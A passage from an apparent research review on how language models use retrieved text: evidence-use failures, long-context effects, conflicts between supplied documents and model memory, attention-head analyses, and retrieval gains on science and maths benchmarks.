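The 7-billion-parameter model failed on about 85% of the questions it couldn't answer without text, even though the passage contained the answer. When given text, it also failed on about 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The smallest model, with 360 million parameters, got nothing right when given any text, though it had answered only 11 questions correctly without it.

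Vector search lowered the overall scores of all these models by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The oracle passages raised the scores of the three mid-sized models by about 4 to 5 points. Pandey gives 4.2 for the largest, and the same formula gives similar values for the others. In the smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 24.0% without text to 16.5–17.5% with it.

Pandey classified 2,588 failures that occurred with oracle passages. In 61% to 100% of each model's failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Another 24% of the 7-billion model's failures were refusals. Formatting explained only some of the rest. Accepting longer or partly matching answers would raise that model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Telling the 3-billion model that it could ignore unhelpful text made almost no difference.

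These results probably exaggerate the weakness of small models, because many of the oracle passages may not answer the question. Pandey picked passages that contained the answer string, from a sample covering about 2% of English Wikipedia. A sample that small should contain the source article for only a small minority of the questions, yet he found a match for 75.6% of them. Many of those passages may mention "Paris" or "1994" in an unrelated context. A model would be right to refuse to answer from such a passage, and output unrelated to the passage would be unsurprising. Pandey saw little change when he removed the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages, but if unrelated passages were common, many would remain.

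Other experiments suggest that models of this size can make use of better text. Retrieval greatly helped the 2.7-billion-weight model in Mallen and colleagues' study. In Joren and colleagues' tests, supplying text raised the scores of Mistral, which has 7 billion weights, from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue. Their grading was more lenient than exact matching, but they graded the closed-book answers the same way. Small models waste a lot of good evidence, although probably less than 85% of it.

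### The same evidence in a longer text

Pandey's experiment changes what the model reads, but doesn't separate finding evidence from using it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, ran five open models with 8 to 24 billion weights on the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, the evidence alone, a long text containing the evidence, and retrieved passages. His measure is the share of the possible gain that a condition recovers,

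$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}},$$

where $S_{\text{no}}$ is the score without evidence, $S_{\text{oracle}}$ the score with the evidence alone, and $S_c$ the score under the condition of interest. It is meaningful only if the evidence helps at all, so that $S_{\text{oracle}}$ exceeds $S_{\text{no}}$.

The same final score can represent very different shares of the possible gain. Suppose a model scores 60% with a long text and 90% with the evidence alone. If it scores 10% without evidence, the long text recovers 62.5% of the possible gain. If it scores 50% without evidence, the share is only 25%. The share can also be negative. In Ying and colleagues' experiment with questions from theoretical papers, the relevant documents recovered about 36% of the gain that came from listing the necessary concepts. Mixing in distracting documents lowered the share to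 about −24% (calculated from their averages).

Xia found that models recovered less when he buried evidence in a long artificial text than when he supplied the same evidence compactly. But on more realistic questions with several linked facts, models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages. Retrieval shortened the input but could leave out a necessary fact. Better retrieval narrowed some of these gaps but did not reverse the overall result.

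The first known cause of models' trouble with long inputs was the position of the relevant facts. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used facts near the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle. A 2025 paper whose title also begins with *Lost in the Middle* reproduced this pattern by training models on a mix of tasks, some that required information from far back in the input and others that required information near the end.

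Newer models may no longer have trouble finding simple facts in the middle of long inputs. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, hid 26 simple facts at different positions in very long inputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found all of them. Position still matters on harder tasks. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that models used evidence about a person's preferences less reliably when it came from the middle of a long history. Its real-world data did not isolate the effect of position, because people often repeat their older preferences.

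Longer inputs reduce performance even when the position of the evidence is not the problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Scores fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs were within their advertised limits. Putting the evidence immediately before the question did not prevent the drop. Asking the model to recite the evidence and then solve the problem from that short copy made the drop smaller.

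Distracting text also lowers accuracy, even when the model has the correct passage. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) measured how distracting an irrelevant passage was by the probability that a model, given only that passage, would answer instead of abstaining. Putting a strongly distracting passage (probability above 0.8) beside the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The researchers tested both orders and averaged the results, so position alone can't explain the drop. Passages that distracted one model tended to distract others, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the text itself.

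### Recall, search and supplied documents on one leaderboard

If retrieval simply added facts to a fixed ability to answer, models that did well in one condition would tend to do well in the others. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark suite lets us check. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models separately on recalling facts, using a search engine, and writing answers supported by a supplied document. (A fourth test uses images.) All models used the same search engine. These six show how far the rankings differ:

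| Model | Recall | Search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 69.0% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) | 74.2% (1st) |
| o3 | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) | 36.2% (14th) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (5th) | 77.7% (2nd) | 69.6% (3rd) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14th) | 67.9% (7th) | 58.3% (7th) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% (15th) | 67.3% (8th) | 43.1% (13th) |

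Across all 15 models, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) is roughly 0.2 between recall and search, 0.3 between recall and supplied documents, and 0.04 between search and supplied documents, calculated from the published scores. The models' scores also span a narrower range with search (24 points) than with recall (61 points), so a model with poor recall can still score well with search.

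The columns contain different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the gain from search. The selection of questions also affects the rankings. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably lowered its score and perhaps that of the closely related Gemini 2.5 Pro. The recall questions were ones that five open models had all failed to answer.

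Some of the low recall scores reflect caution. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the recall questions and got 49.6% of the rest right, about the same as GPT-5.1 on the questions it attempted. With search, GPT-5 mini declined 22.5% and got 87.5% of the rest right, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Search gave the model information but may also have made it more willing to answer.

A response fails the document test if a single claim lacks support in the prompt, or if it doesn't properly address the request. A model can therefore find the answer and still fail by adding a true fact from memory. On a sample with human ratings, each automated judge agreed with people about 72% to 76% of the time. Two of the top three models on this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were also the judges, although using both was meant to limit favouritism.

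### Missing text and unused text

Joren and colleagues' MuSiQue results can be used to estimate how much each kind of failure lowers accuracy. The table divides all the questions by outcome and counts abstentions as failures. The last column estimates how much accuracy would rise if every text were sufficient. All figures are calculated from the accuracies above and the share of questions with sufficient text (44.6%).

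| Model | Correct | Failed, insufficient text | Failed, sufficient text | Gain if all text were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 28% | 7% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 21% | 7% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 33% | 12% | 19 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16% | 50% | 34% | 7 points |

For the three larger models, about three-quarters of the failures occurred when the text was insufficient, and better retrieval would fix many of them. Gemma also failed more often when the text was insufficient, but it usually failed even with sufficient text, so giving it the missing text would help much less. The estimate assumes that the questions with insufficient text are no harder than the others, so it probably overstates all four gains.

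*Seeking in Space* (2026) found a similar division for newer models in a test with images, where models explored a scene and then answered questions about it. With all the evidence in view, strong proprietary models scored 0.78 to 0.88. They lost points mainly when they never found the evidence or it had dropped out of their input. The weakest models scored 0.13 to 0.38 with all the evidence in view, little better than with none.

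Strong models can still fail to use text they are given. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared six frontier models on clean evidence and on evidence buried among irrelevant material. With clean evidence, their scores were within 6.5 points of one another, near the top of the scale. When the evidence was buried and questions required four or five linked steps, the range widened to 13.9 points, and every developer's model lost accuracy. These models can now answer most factual questions when given a single passage that contains the answer. They fail to use text mainly when they must assemble an answer from scattered pieces or recognise that a piece is missing.

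## Experiments in which retrieved text contradicts the model's memory

When a model reads a true page and answers correctly, the answer may have come from the page or from the weights. A false page can show which. Suppose a model answers closed-book that Lena Orsatti, the invented architect, grew up in Uruguay, then reads a page that says she grew up in Norway and answers "Norway". The model would hardly have produced that answer from memory, so the page supplied it. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Conflict experiments measure how readily a model answers from the text instead of its memory. They don't show how often true text supplies an answer in ordinary use, because the experimenters pick questions the model already has an answer to.

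### How to build a conflict

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used one of the more careful procedures:

1. Ask the model a question closed-book. Record its answer, right or wrong, and have it write a short passage of background in support.
2. Pick an opposing answer. For PopQA, the test of popular and obscure facts, this was another entity of the same type. For StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several facts, it was the opposite answer.
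3. Have ChatGPT write a passage that supports the opposing answer.
4. Check with a separate model that each passage really supports its answer.
5. Give the model its own passage and ask again. If the answer changes, drop the question.
6. Ask the question with the opposing passage in the input, and see which answer the model picks.

On PopQA, the fifth step removed between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers, depending on the model. These answers had changed even though the model had just written the passage itself.

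Most studies report a memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c},$$

where $f_m$ is how often the model gives the remembered answer and $f_c$ how often it gives the one in the text. The ratio leaves out every other response. A model that gives the remembered answer 17% of the time, the text's answer 47% of the time and something else in the other 36% has a ratio of 27%.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) lists three kinds of conflict, following a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. One is context-memory conflict, in which supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Another survey, *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), gives newer information as a common cause of this kind. For example, a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup will have learned that Argentina are the reigning champions, which a report of Spain's win in the 2026 final contradicts.

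In an inter-context conflict, the supplied texts contradict each other. *Who's Who* (2024) builds such conflicts from Wikipedia pages about different people or things that share a name, so the question has several answers even if every page is accurate. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's weights hold inconsistent information, and its answer changes with the wording of the question.

### Swapped names, many passages and fluent counter-evidence

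Early studies of text against memory seem to disagree about which one models prefer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the name that answered a question with a different name throughout the source passage. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage for a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. They gave the altered passages to T5, a language model they had trained on Natural Questions, and counted only questions that T5 had answered correctly with the original text. T5 rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It still gave the original answer on up to 20% of questions, and a version trained on news questions did so on up to 75%.

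Much of this reliance on memory came from training on the same answers. T5's memorisation ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training questions, but 1.5% on those with unfamiliar answers. The ratio for familiar answers also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues cut the ratio to 2.6% or less by adding passages with swapped names to the training data. This also raised accuracy on unaltered questions of unfamiliar kinds by 4 to 7 points.

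In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) thought that testing a model with a single passage was unrealistic. They used a T5-based system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages together, and replaced the answer with another name in every passage that contained it. The memorisation ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

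Xie and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, without training them for the task. Like T5, most tended not to accept swapped names. But the same models usually accepted a false answer when ChatGPT wrote a whole passage supporting it.

| Study | False text | Reader | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | One passage, name swapped | T5, trained on one passage per question | 27% (familiar answers), 1.5% (unfamiliar) |
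| Chen and colleagues | 100 passages, name swapped wherever it appeared | T5-based, trained on 100 passages per question | 3.6% and 8.5% (two tests) |
| Xie and colleagues | Two fluent passages | Eight general-purpose models | 1.7–15.8% (PopQA), 2.6–44.9% (StrategyQA) |

The results differ less than their summaries suggest. The high figures come mainly from models trained on the same answers, or from text with a clumsy substitution.

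Chen and colleagues' system behaved differently when the passages disagreed. With the name swapped in a random half of the relevant passages, it gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% on Natural Questions, so it seems to have used memory to choose between them. The system also relied on a few top-ranked passages. Altering the top quarter changed about 30% of answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter.

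A model can also have a low memorisation ratio without understanding the text. Chen and colleagues negated every sentence that contained the answer, for example by writing that the 1995 Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "did not win" their division. The system still gave the original answer on 71% of questions. It had apparently learned to pick out a name or date of the right type. Fouilhé and colleagues found something similar in the smallest of the Pythia models, an open family of increasing size. Changing "is" to "is not" in a false claim about a capital city made little difference to a model with 160 million weights, but it made the model with 12 billion weights 42 points less likely to repeat the false capital.

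### Checking a proposed reconciliation

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that these studies can't contradict each other because they put models in different situations. When a model sees only one document, the document's coherence determines the outcome. When the model has already stated its own answer, or another passage supports that answer, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions name a source to use, the instructions determine the outcome.

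The idea is sensible, but the figures behind it don't match the original studies well. Jeripity Venkata writes that models in Longpre and colleagues' study ignored the document about 47% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' summary of that experiment, 47% of answers followed the document and only 17% kept the original answer. The 49-point gap with Xie and colleagues' study makes sense only if 47% is the rate of following the document, since the gap is 96% minus 47% and the 96% is a rate of following the text. The memorisation ratio is about 27% in Longpre and colleagues' study and 4% in Xie and colleagues'.

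The 96% figure probably comes from ChatGPT's result on PopQA, where its memorisation ratio was 3.7% with two opposing passages. Other models followed the text less. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, still gave its memorised answer on StrategyQA 45% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata's explanation for Chen and colleagues' low ratio, the volume of evidence, is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues tested some systems that had trained on many passages and then read only one. On Natural Questions, those trained on 20 to 100 passages had ratios of 0.4% to 1.6%, as low as when they read the full set, while a system trained on single passages had a ratio of 14.1%. On TriviaQA, among systems that read one passage, training on 100 passages instead of one lowered the ratio from 34.8% to 13.3%. Reading all 100 lowered it further, to 8.5%.

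A better explanation is that the systems learned in training how much to rely on retrieved text. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer 48.5% of the time, and a set of 100 contained it 88.7% of the time. Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the quality of the retriever. The worse the passages were in training, the more the model later ignored good ones. The three-part scheme includes neither this effect nor the overlap between training and test answers.

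The claim about coherence has better support, though not from Jeripity Venkata's own experiments, which used only short assertive sentences. Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of text on the same models. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) across 31 open models. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

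Fluency may be only part of the cause. A longer passage can repeat its claim, and stating a false capital twice made every Pythia model choose it 85–97% of the time. Length by itself can also make a model more or less likely to give the false answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same filler made one of the Ministral models 39 percentage points less likely to give it.

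### What happens when the model states its answer first

Jeripity Venkata's experiments on the other two situations are more useful. They used 450 PopQA questions and one-sentence false claims, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". In the simplest condition, the model saw the claim and then the question. In another, it answered the question from memory and then saw the claim in the next turn. In a smaller run of 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false claim.

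| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Claim alone | After own answer: obscure / popular subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |

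(The "claim alone" figures for Llama and DeepSeek are averages over the popularity groups.)

When given only the claim, all the models except Llama almost always followed it, however famous the subject. Once they had stated their own answer, all but Gemini kept it noticeably more often for popular subjects. The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the text even for well-known facts, but in the paper's results that is the rate for obscure ones.

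Stating the answer first may not be the only cause of the change. In the two-turn version, the message with the false claim began "New source disagrees", a warning that the simplest condition lacked. A one-turn version that quoted the model's earlier answer back to it, without those words, left GPT-5.5 at 98.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that only the structure of the conversation mattered, but the two-turn version also added the warning.

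Instructions had the largest effect. Every model followed the document essentially every time when told to rely only on it. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini mostly ignored the same document, but Llama and DeepSeek still followed it in at least half of cases. Jeripity Venkata also quotes *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) as finding that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that required its own knowledge dropped from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

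Any high rate of answers that follow the retrieved text is hard to interpret. A person who hears "The director of this film is David Nutter. Who directed this film?" may reasonably take it as a comprehension exercise. A model that answers "David Nutter" may have accepted the claim, or it may have taken the question to be about what the text says.

Small changes of wording can have the same effect as an explicit instruction. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false claim about a country's capital and varied only the question. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer 0% of the time with the usual "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This may be because the first wording looks like a reading exercise and the second like common knowledge. The weights contained the right answer throughout, but a test with only the first wording would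 have suggested that the false claim had completely displaced it.

### What a good reader would do

Following the text can be correct, since a model that always kept its own answer couldn't use a retrieved page to correct an outdated one. To judge whether models follow text too often, we need an estimate of how often they should.

Suppose memory is right with probability $m$ on a certain kind of question, a text is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. The two disagree, and exactly one of them is right. Either the text is right and memory wrong, which has probability $r(1-m)$, or memory is right and the text wrong, which has probability $m(1-r)$. So the probability that the text is right is

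$$P(\text{text right}) = \frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + m(1-r)}.$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, this is $0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)$, or about 0.31. With $m = 0.5$ and the same text, it is 0.8. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{text right})}{P(\text{memory right})} = \frac{r/(1-r)}{m/(1-m)},$$

so the text is the better bet exactly when $r$ is greater than $m$.

When the retrieved text has a 31% chance of being right, a good reader would keep its own answer every time and be right in 69% of cases. Following the text at random 31% of the time would make it right in only about 57%. But a batch of questions mixes facts the model knows well with facts it barely knows, so the average follow rate still gives a rough idea of how much weight each source gets.

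Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages on each side, so their results allow such a comparison. On PopQA, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were right on about half of the questions they attempted closed-book, so $m$ is about 0.5. If each passage is independently right 80% of the time, each extra passage on one side multiplies the odds that that side is right by four. The middle column is calculated from that assumption, and the other two are the measured memorisation ratios.

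| Passages for / against the remembered answer | Formula | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 6% | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 / 2 | 20% | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 / 2 | 50% | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 / 1 | 80% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 / 0 | 94% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

ChatGPT is within about 13 points of the formula in every row. So when nothing opposed the false text, ChatGPT accepted it about as often as a sensible reader would with two fairly reliable sources and a memory that is wrong half the time. Xie and colleagues describe this as being easily deceived. GPT-4 favoured its own answer more than the formula does, by as much as 30 points.

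Xie and colleagues call the preference for the remembered answer a strong confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4 better than the other models. With one passage on each side, the average ratio across all eight models was 54% (calculated), compared with the 50% that a reader with no memory would get. GPT-4's ratio rose to 80% for the most popular subjects, but that could be justified if its memory was right about 80% of the time on those subjects.

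The supporting passage in these tests could be written by the model itself. Adding such a passage to an opposing one made the model give its remembered answer much more often, and this effect has to come from elicitation. Irrelevant text can make the remembered answer less common. After one unrelated passage, ChatGPT gave the remembered answer on only 9.8% of questions and declined to answer 72%.

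The averages hide at least one failure. Some models' answers depended on the order of the two passages, which has no bearing on which passage is true. Llama 2 7B gave the remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when it came last. PaLM 2, a Google model, went from 39% to 72%. GPT-4's rate hardly changed.

The newer models in Jeripity Venkata's study look worse by this standard when they see a claim alone. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory, but it followed the false claim 98.4% of the time. That rate would be appropriate only if unsourced sentences were right about 99% of the time. Its follow rate was also almost the same for obscure subjects (99.3%) and popular ones (98.7%), which is more telling because good readers would follow a moderately reliable text on facts they barely know and keep their own answers on facts they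 know well.

GPT-5.5 did behave a little like this after stating its own answer. This suggests that it had some information about how reliable its memory of each fact was, but did not use that information when answering the simplest prompt.

The formula has limits. Both sources can be wrong, which happens in about 7% of disagreements if $m = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$ and their errors never coincide. And $r$ should depend on the claim as well as the source. Some of Jeripity Venkata's random substitutions were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama often rejected such claims, rightly, and this shouldn't count as stubbornness.

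It also matters whether a model's knowledge varies across the questions. Of the 31 models Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 gave the remembered capital clearly more often for countries that people mention often. This pattern disappeared in the largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models trained on so much text that they know even obscure capitals well. If so, it would be reasonable for them to treat well-known and obscure countries alike, but they should nearly always have kept the true capital, and under the question-and-answer wording they almost never did.

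### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

When a model can't determine which source is right, it can still report the disagreement to the user. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether current models do this. They took 150 university-level multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote documents supporting the wrong answer, from casual posts to scientific articles. The tested models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

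After reading an encyclopedia-style document that gave a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in most cases. They did the same on conflicts from Xie and colleagues' dataset, but not on FaithEval, a test whose texts openly contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

Following the document could still be defensible under the formula. If memory is right 90% of the time and an encyclopedia article is right 97% of the time, the article is right in about 78% of the conflicts. Failing to mention the conflict is harder to defend, because a warning takes only one sentence, yet only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models gave the fewest warnings about them.

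Models that warned the user were much more likely to keep the correct answer. But a model that has learned a fact well may be more likely both to notice the conflict and to keep its answer, so this doesn't prove that noticing the conflict caused the model to keep it. Some responses, mostly from Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B, pointed out the conflict and then gave the document's answer. Gemini and the two open models also noted conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so a user who sees only the final response gets less warning than the reasoning would justify.

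Luo and colleagues then set more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the false document. Claude Sonnet 5 often refused high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the error. All the models gave fewer warnings as the document became more plausible, with warnings falling from nearly every response to about a quarter. Some of the warnings may have been false alarms, because models occasionally reported a conflict in documents based on the correct answer.

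All of these conflicts are artificial. The DRUID dataset (Hagström and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs claims with documents from real searches. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, findings from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to such documents. For example, assertive wording makes models follow artificial passages more often, but it had almost no relation to how much they used real ones. Chen and colleagues (2022) found a related difference. Their system favoured its original answer less when the alternative came from an older edition of Wikipedia or another valid reading of the question than when it was a random name. Experiments with random substitutions may therefore overstate how much models resist real updates.

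### Attention heads that favour memory or text

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that resolve conflicts between memory and supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next word, then compared the probability of the capital city the model remembered with that of the one in the text. In every model family, the two probabilities diverged clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits the evidence that models extract a stored fact after the early and middle layers.

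In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick identified individual attention heads that promoted either the remembered answer or the one in the text. If such heads had fixed roles, turning one up or down would control how much a model relies on its documents. Jin and colleagues (2024) also distinguished memory heads from context heads, though according to Jeripity Venkata, heads have other functions besides the main one the label describes.

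Later work made the control look less dependable. Yu and colleagues had used only one form of question about one set of facts, the world's capitals. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, by Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong (2025), introduced ParaConflict, a set of conflicts about six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and companies' founders. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, its main findings were that a slight change in the degree of conflict could turn a memory head into a context head or the reverse, and that the effects of changing several heads didn't simply add up. Adjusting one head, or a few at once, may therefore not move a model reliably towards either source.

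One possible reason is that the same head handles information from both sources. Suppose a head copies information from the position of the word "Poland". Earlier layers may have added the remembered capital, "Warsaw", there, and attention to a preceding false claim may have added "London". The head would then promote whichever answer was stronger in that prompt, and a researcher who tested only one kind of prompt would label the head according to the stronger source in those prompts.

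*ReDeEP* (Zhongxiang Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a model is given a document but produces an answer the document doesn't support. According to Jeripity Venkata, it traces these errors to two faults. Attention heads that should copy from the document fail to retain what they attended to, and feed-forward layers add so much stored knowledge that it overwrites the document's content. Interventions on the network provided evidence that both faults cause the errors.

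Unlike observation, an intervention of this kind can show that a head contributed to an answer on a particular prompt, as when weakening the head changes the answer from "London" to "Warsaw". This doesn't show that the head stores the fact or that it has the same role for other questions. Other heads might also be able to take over its work, since models often have several separate routes to the same fact. Controlling which source a model uses also doesn't help it tell which source is right, so a model adjusted to favour text will accept false claims as well as true corrections.

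In principle, the method could also separate supply from elicitation. An experimenter could take questions that a model gets wrong closed-book but right with a retrieved page, and block the heads that copy from the page. If the model still answered correctly, the page would have worked as a reminder, and if it didn't, the model had probably copied the answer. But this test requires heads that keep the same role across prompts, and ParaConflict suggests that many don't.

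## Retrieval on science, mathematics and coding tests

Most of the tests so far ask for a fact, so a page that states the fact helps. Tests of science, mathematics and coding are instead designed to make the inference difficult. AIME, an American competition for secondary schools, needs no mathematics beyond the school syllabus. GPQA has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard for outsiders even with unrestricted web access. If documents raise scores on tests like these, it isn't obvious how they helped. By the reasoning-tree argument, the gain should be only modest unless a page contains a result close to the answer.

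### Plain retrieval from a large collection

Earlier studies had mostly found that retrieval left scores on such tests unchanged or lowered them. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, suspected that the document collections were the problem. Wikipedia was too narrow, and the one open collection on the scale of the web needed over 12 terabytes of memory to search quickly.

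CompactDS is a smaller collection that combines a crawl of the web, filtered from 894 billion words down to 172 billion, with textbooks, mathematics pages, academic papers, code and forum posts. It has 639 million documents, cut into about 1.85 billion passages of up to 256 words.

The retrieval itself was simple. The test question served as the query. A small network picked up to 1,000 candidates by comparing compressed vectors, a larger network scored these again, and the best ten went into the input before the question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

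| Test | Without retrieval | With CompactDS | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 68.9% | 75.3% | 6.4 | 9% |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 39.8% | 53.1% | 13.3 | 33% |
| AGI Eval (exams such as the SAT) | 56.2% | 58.9% | 2.7 | 5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9% | 55.9% | 9.0 | 19% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 32.4% | 2.5 | 8% |

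Lyu and colleagues report only relative gains in their abstract. The gains for MMLU Pro and MATH match the table, but those for MMLU (10%) and GPQA (14%) don't. The GPQA figure seems to combine the best score for each subject from different retrieval settings. In the standard setting, the model answered about 11 more of GPQA's 448 questions correctly with retrieval than without, which could be chance. Its score was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

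How much each source helped depended on the test. The mathematics pages alone raised the MATH score by 5.8 points, while the textbooks lowered it by one point. On MMLU Pro, the textbooks raised the score by 7.6 points, the most of any single source. Of the two Wikipedia collections, the one most common in retrieval research raised the MMLU Pro score by 2.1 points and slightly lowered the MATH score.

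A better search might have helped more. Lyu and colleagues also took the top 100 passages for each question and kept the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the right answer. This raised the MMLU Pro score to 63.1%, above the 57.8% that a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored without retrieval. But this score is an optimistic upper bound, because using the right answer to choose passages can also select ones that push the model towards it by accident.

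Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, trained a retriever for questions that need reasoning. Most retrievers learn from short factual queries whose wording resembles that of the right page. Shao and colleagues had a language model read educational documents and write hard questions that each document would help answer. For each question, the model then wrote a decoy document that looked relevant but didn't help.

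With this retriever, Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.9 points on MMLU (71.1% to 75.0%), and Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.1 points on GPQA (31.3% to 38.4%). The abstract's figures of 6.4% and 22.6% are again relative gains, and the first comes from a version in which the model rewrote the queries. The GPQA gain is only 14 questions if Shao and colleagues used the 198-question GPQA Diamond subset, as the percentages suggest. When Qwen rewrote the questions as longer queries, the GPQA gain fell from 7.1 points to 4.1, and an older retriever's gain fell from 5.1 points to zero.

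Searching separately for each step of a problem may work better. *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had a model split each problem into subquestions and search Wikipedia for each one, using a query that described the reasoning it needed. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored 42.4% on GPQA without retrieval, 46.0% with ordinary retrieval and 51.0% with this method. Searching with the plain subquestions gave only 46.0%, so the wording of the queries probably mattered most. On MMLU's college chemistry questions, ordinary retrieval lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 49.5% to 43.0%.

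### Reasoning models and the same documents

Most of these models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained to follow instructions but not to write long chains of thought. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, repeated the CompactDS procedure on three pairs of models, each with an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same family. The instruction-tuned models gained modestly on AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The reasoning models started from much higher scores and gained little or got worse.

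In the main experiment, with three reasoning models and six sets of problems, retrieval from CompactDS lowered every model's average score, by about 1, 5 and 13 points (calculated). The strongest model, Qwen3-32B, lost the most. Its score on the newer programming problems fell from 46.5% to 28.4%.

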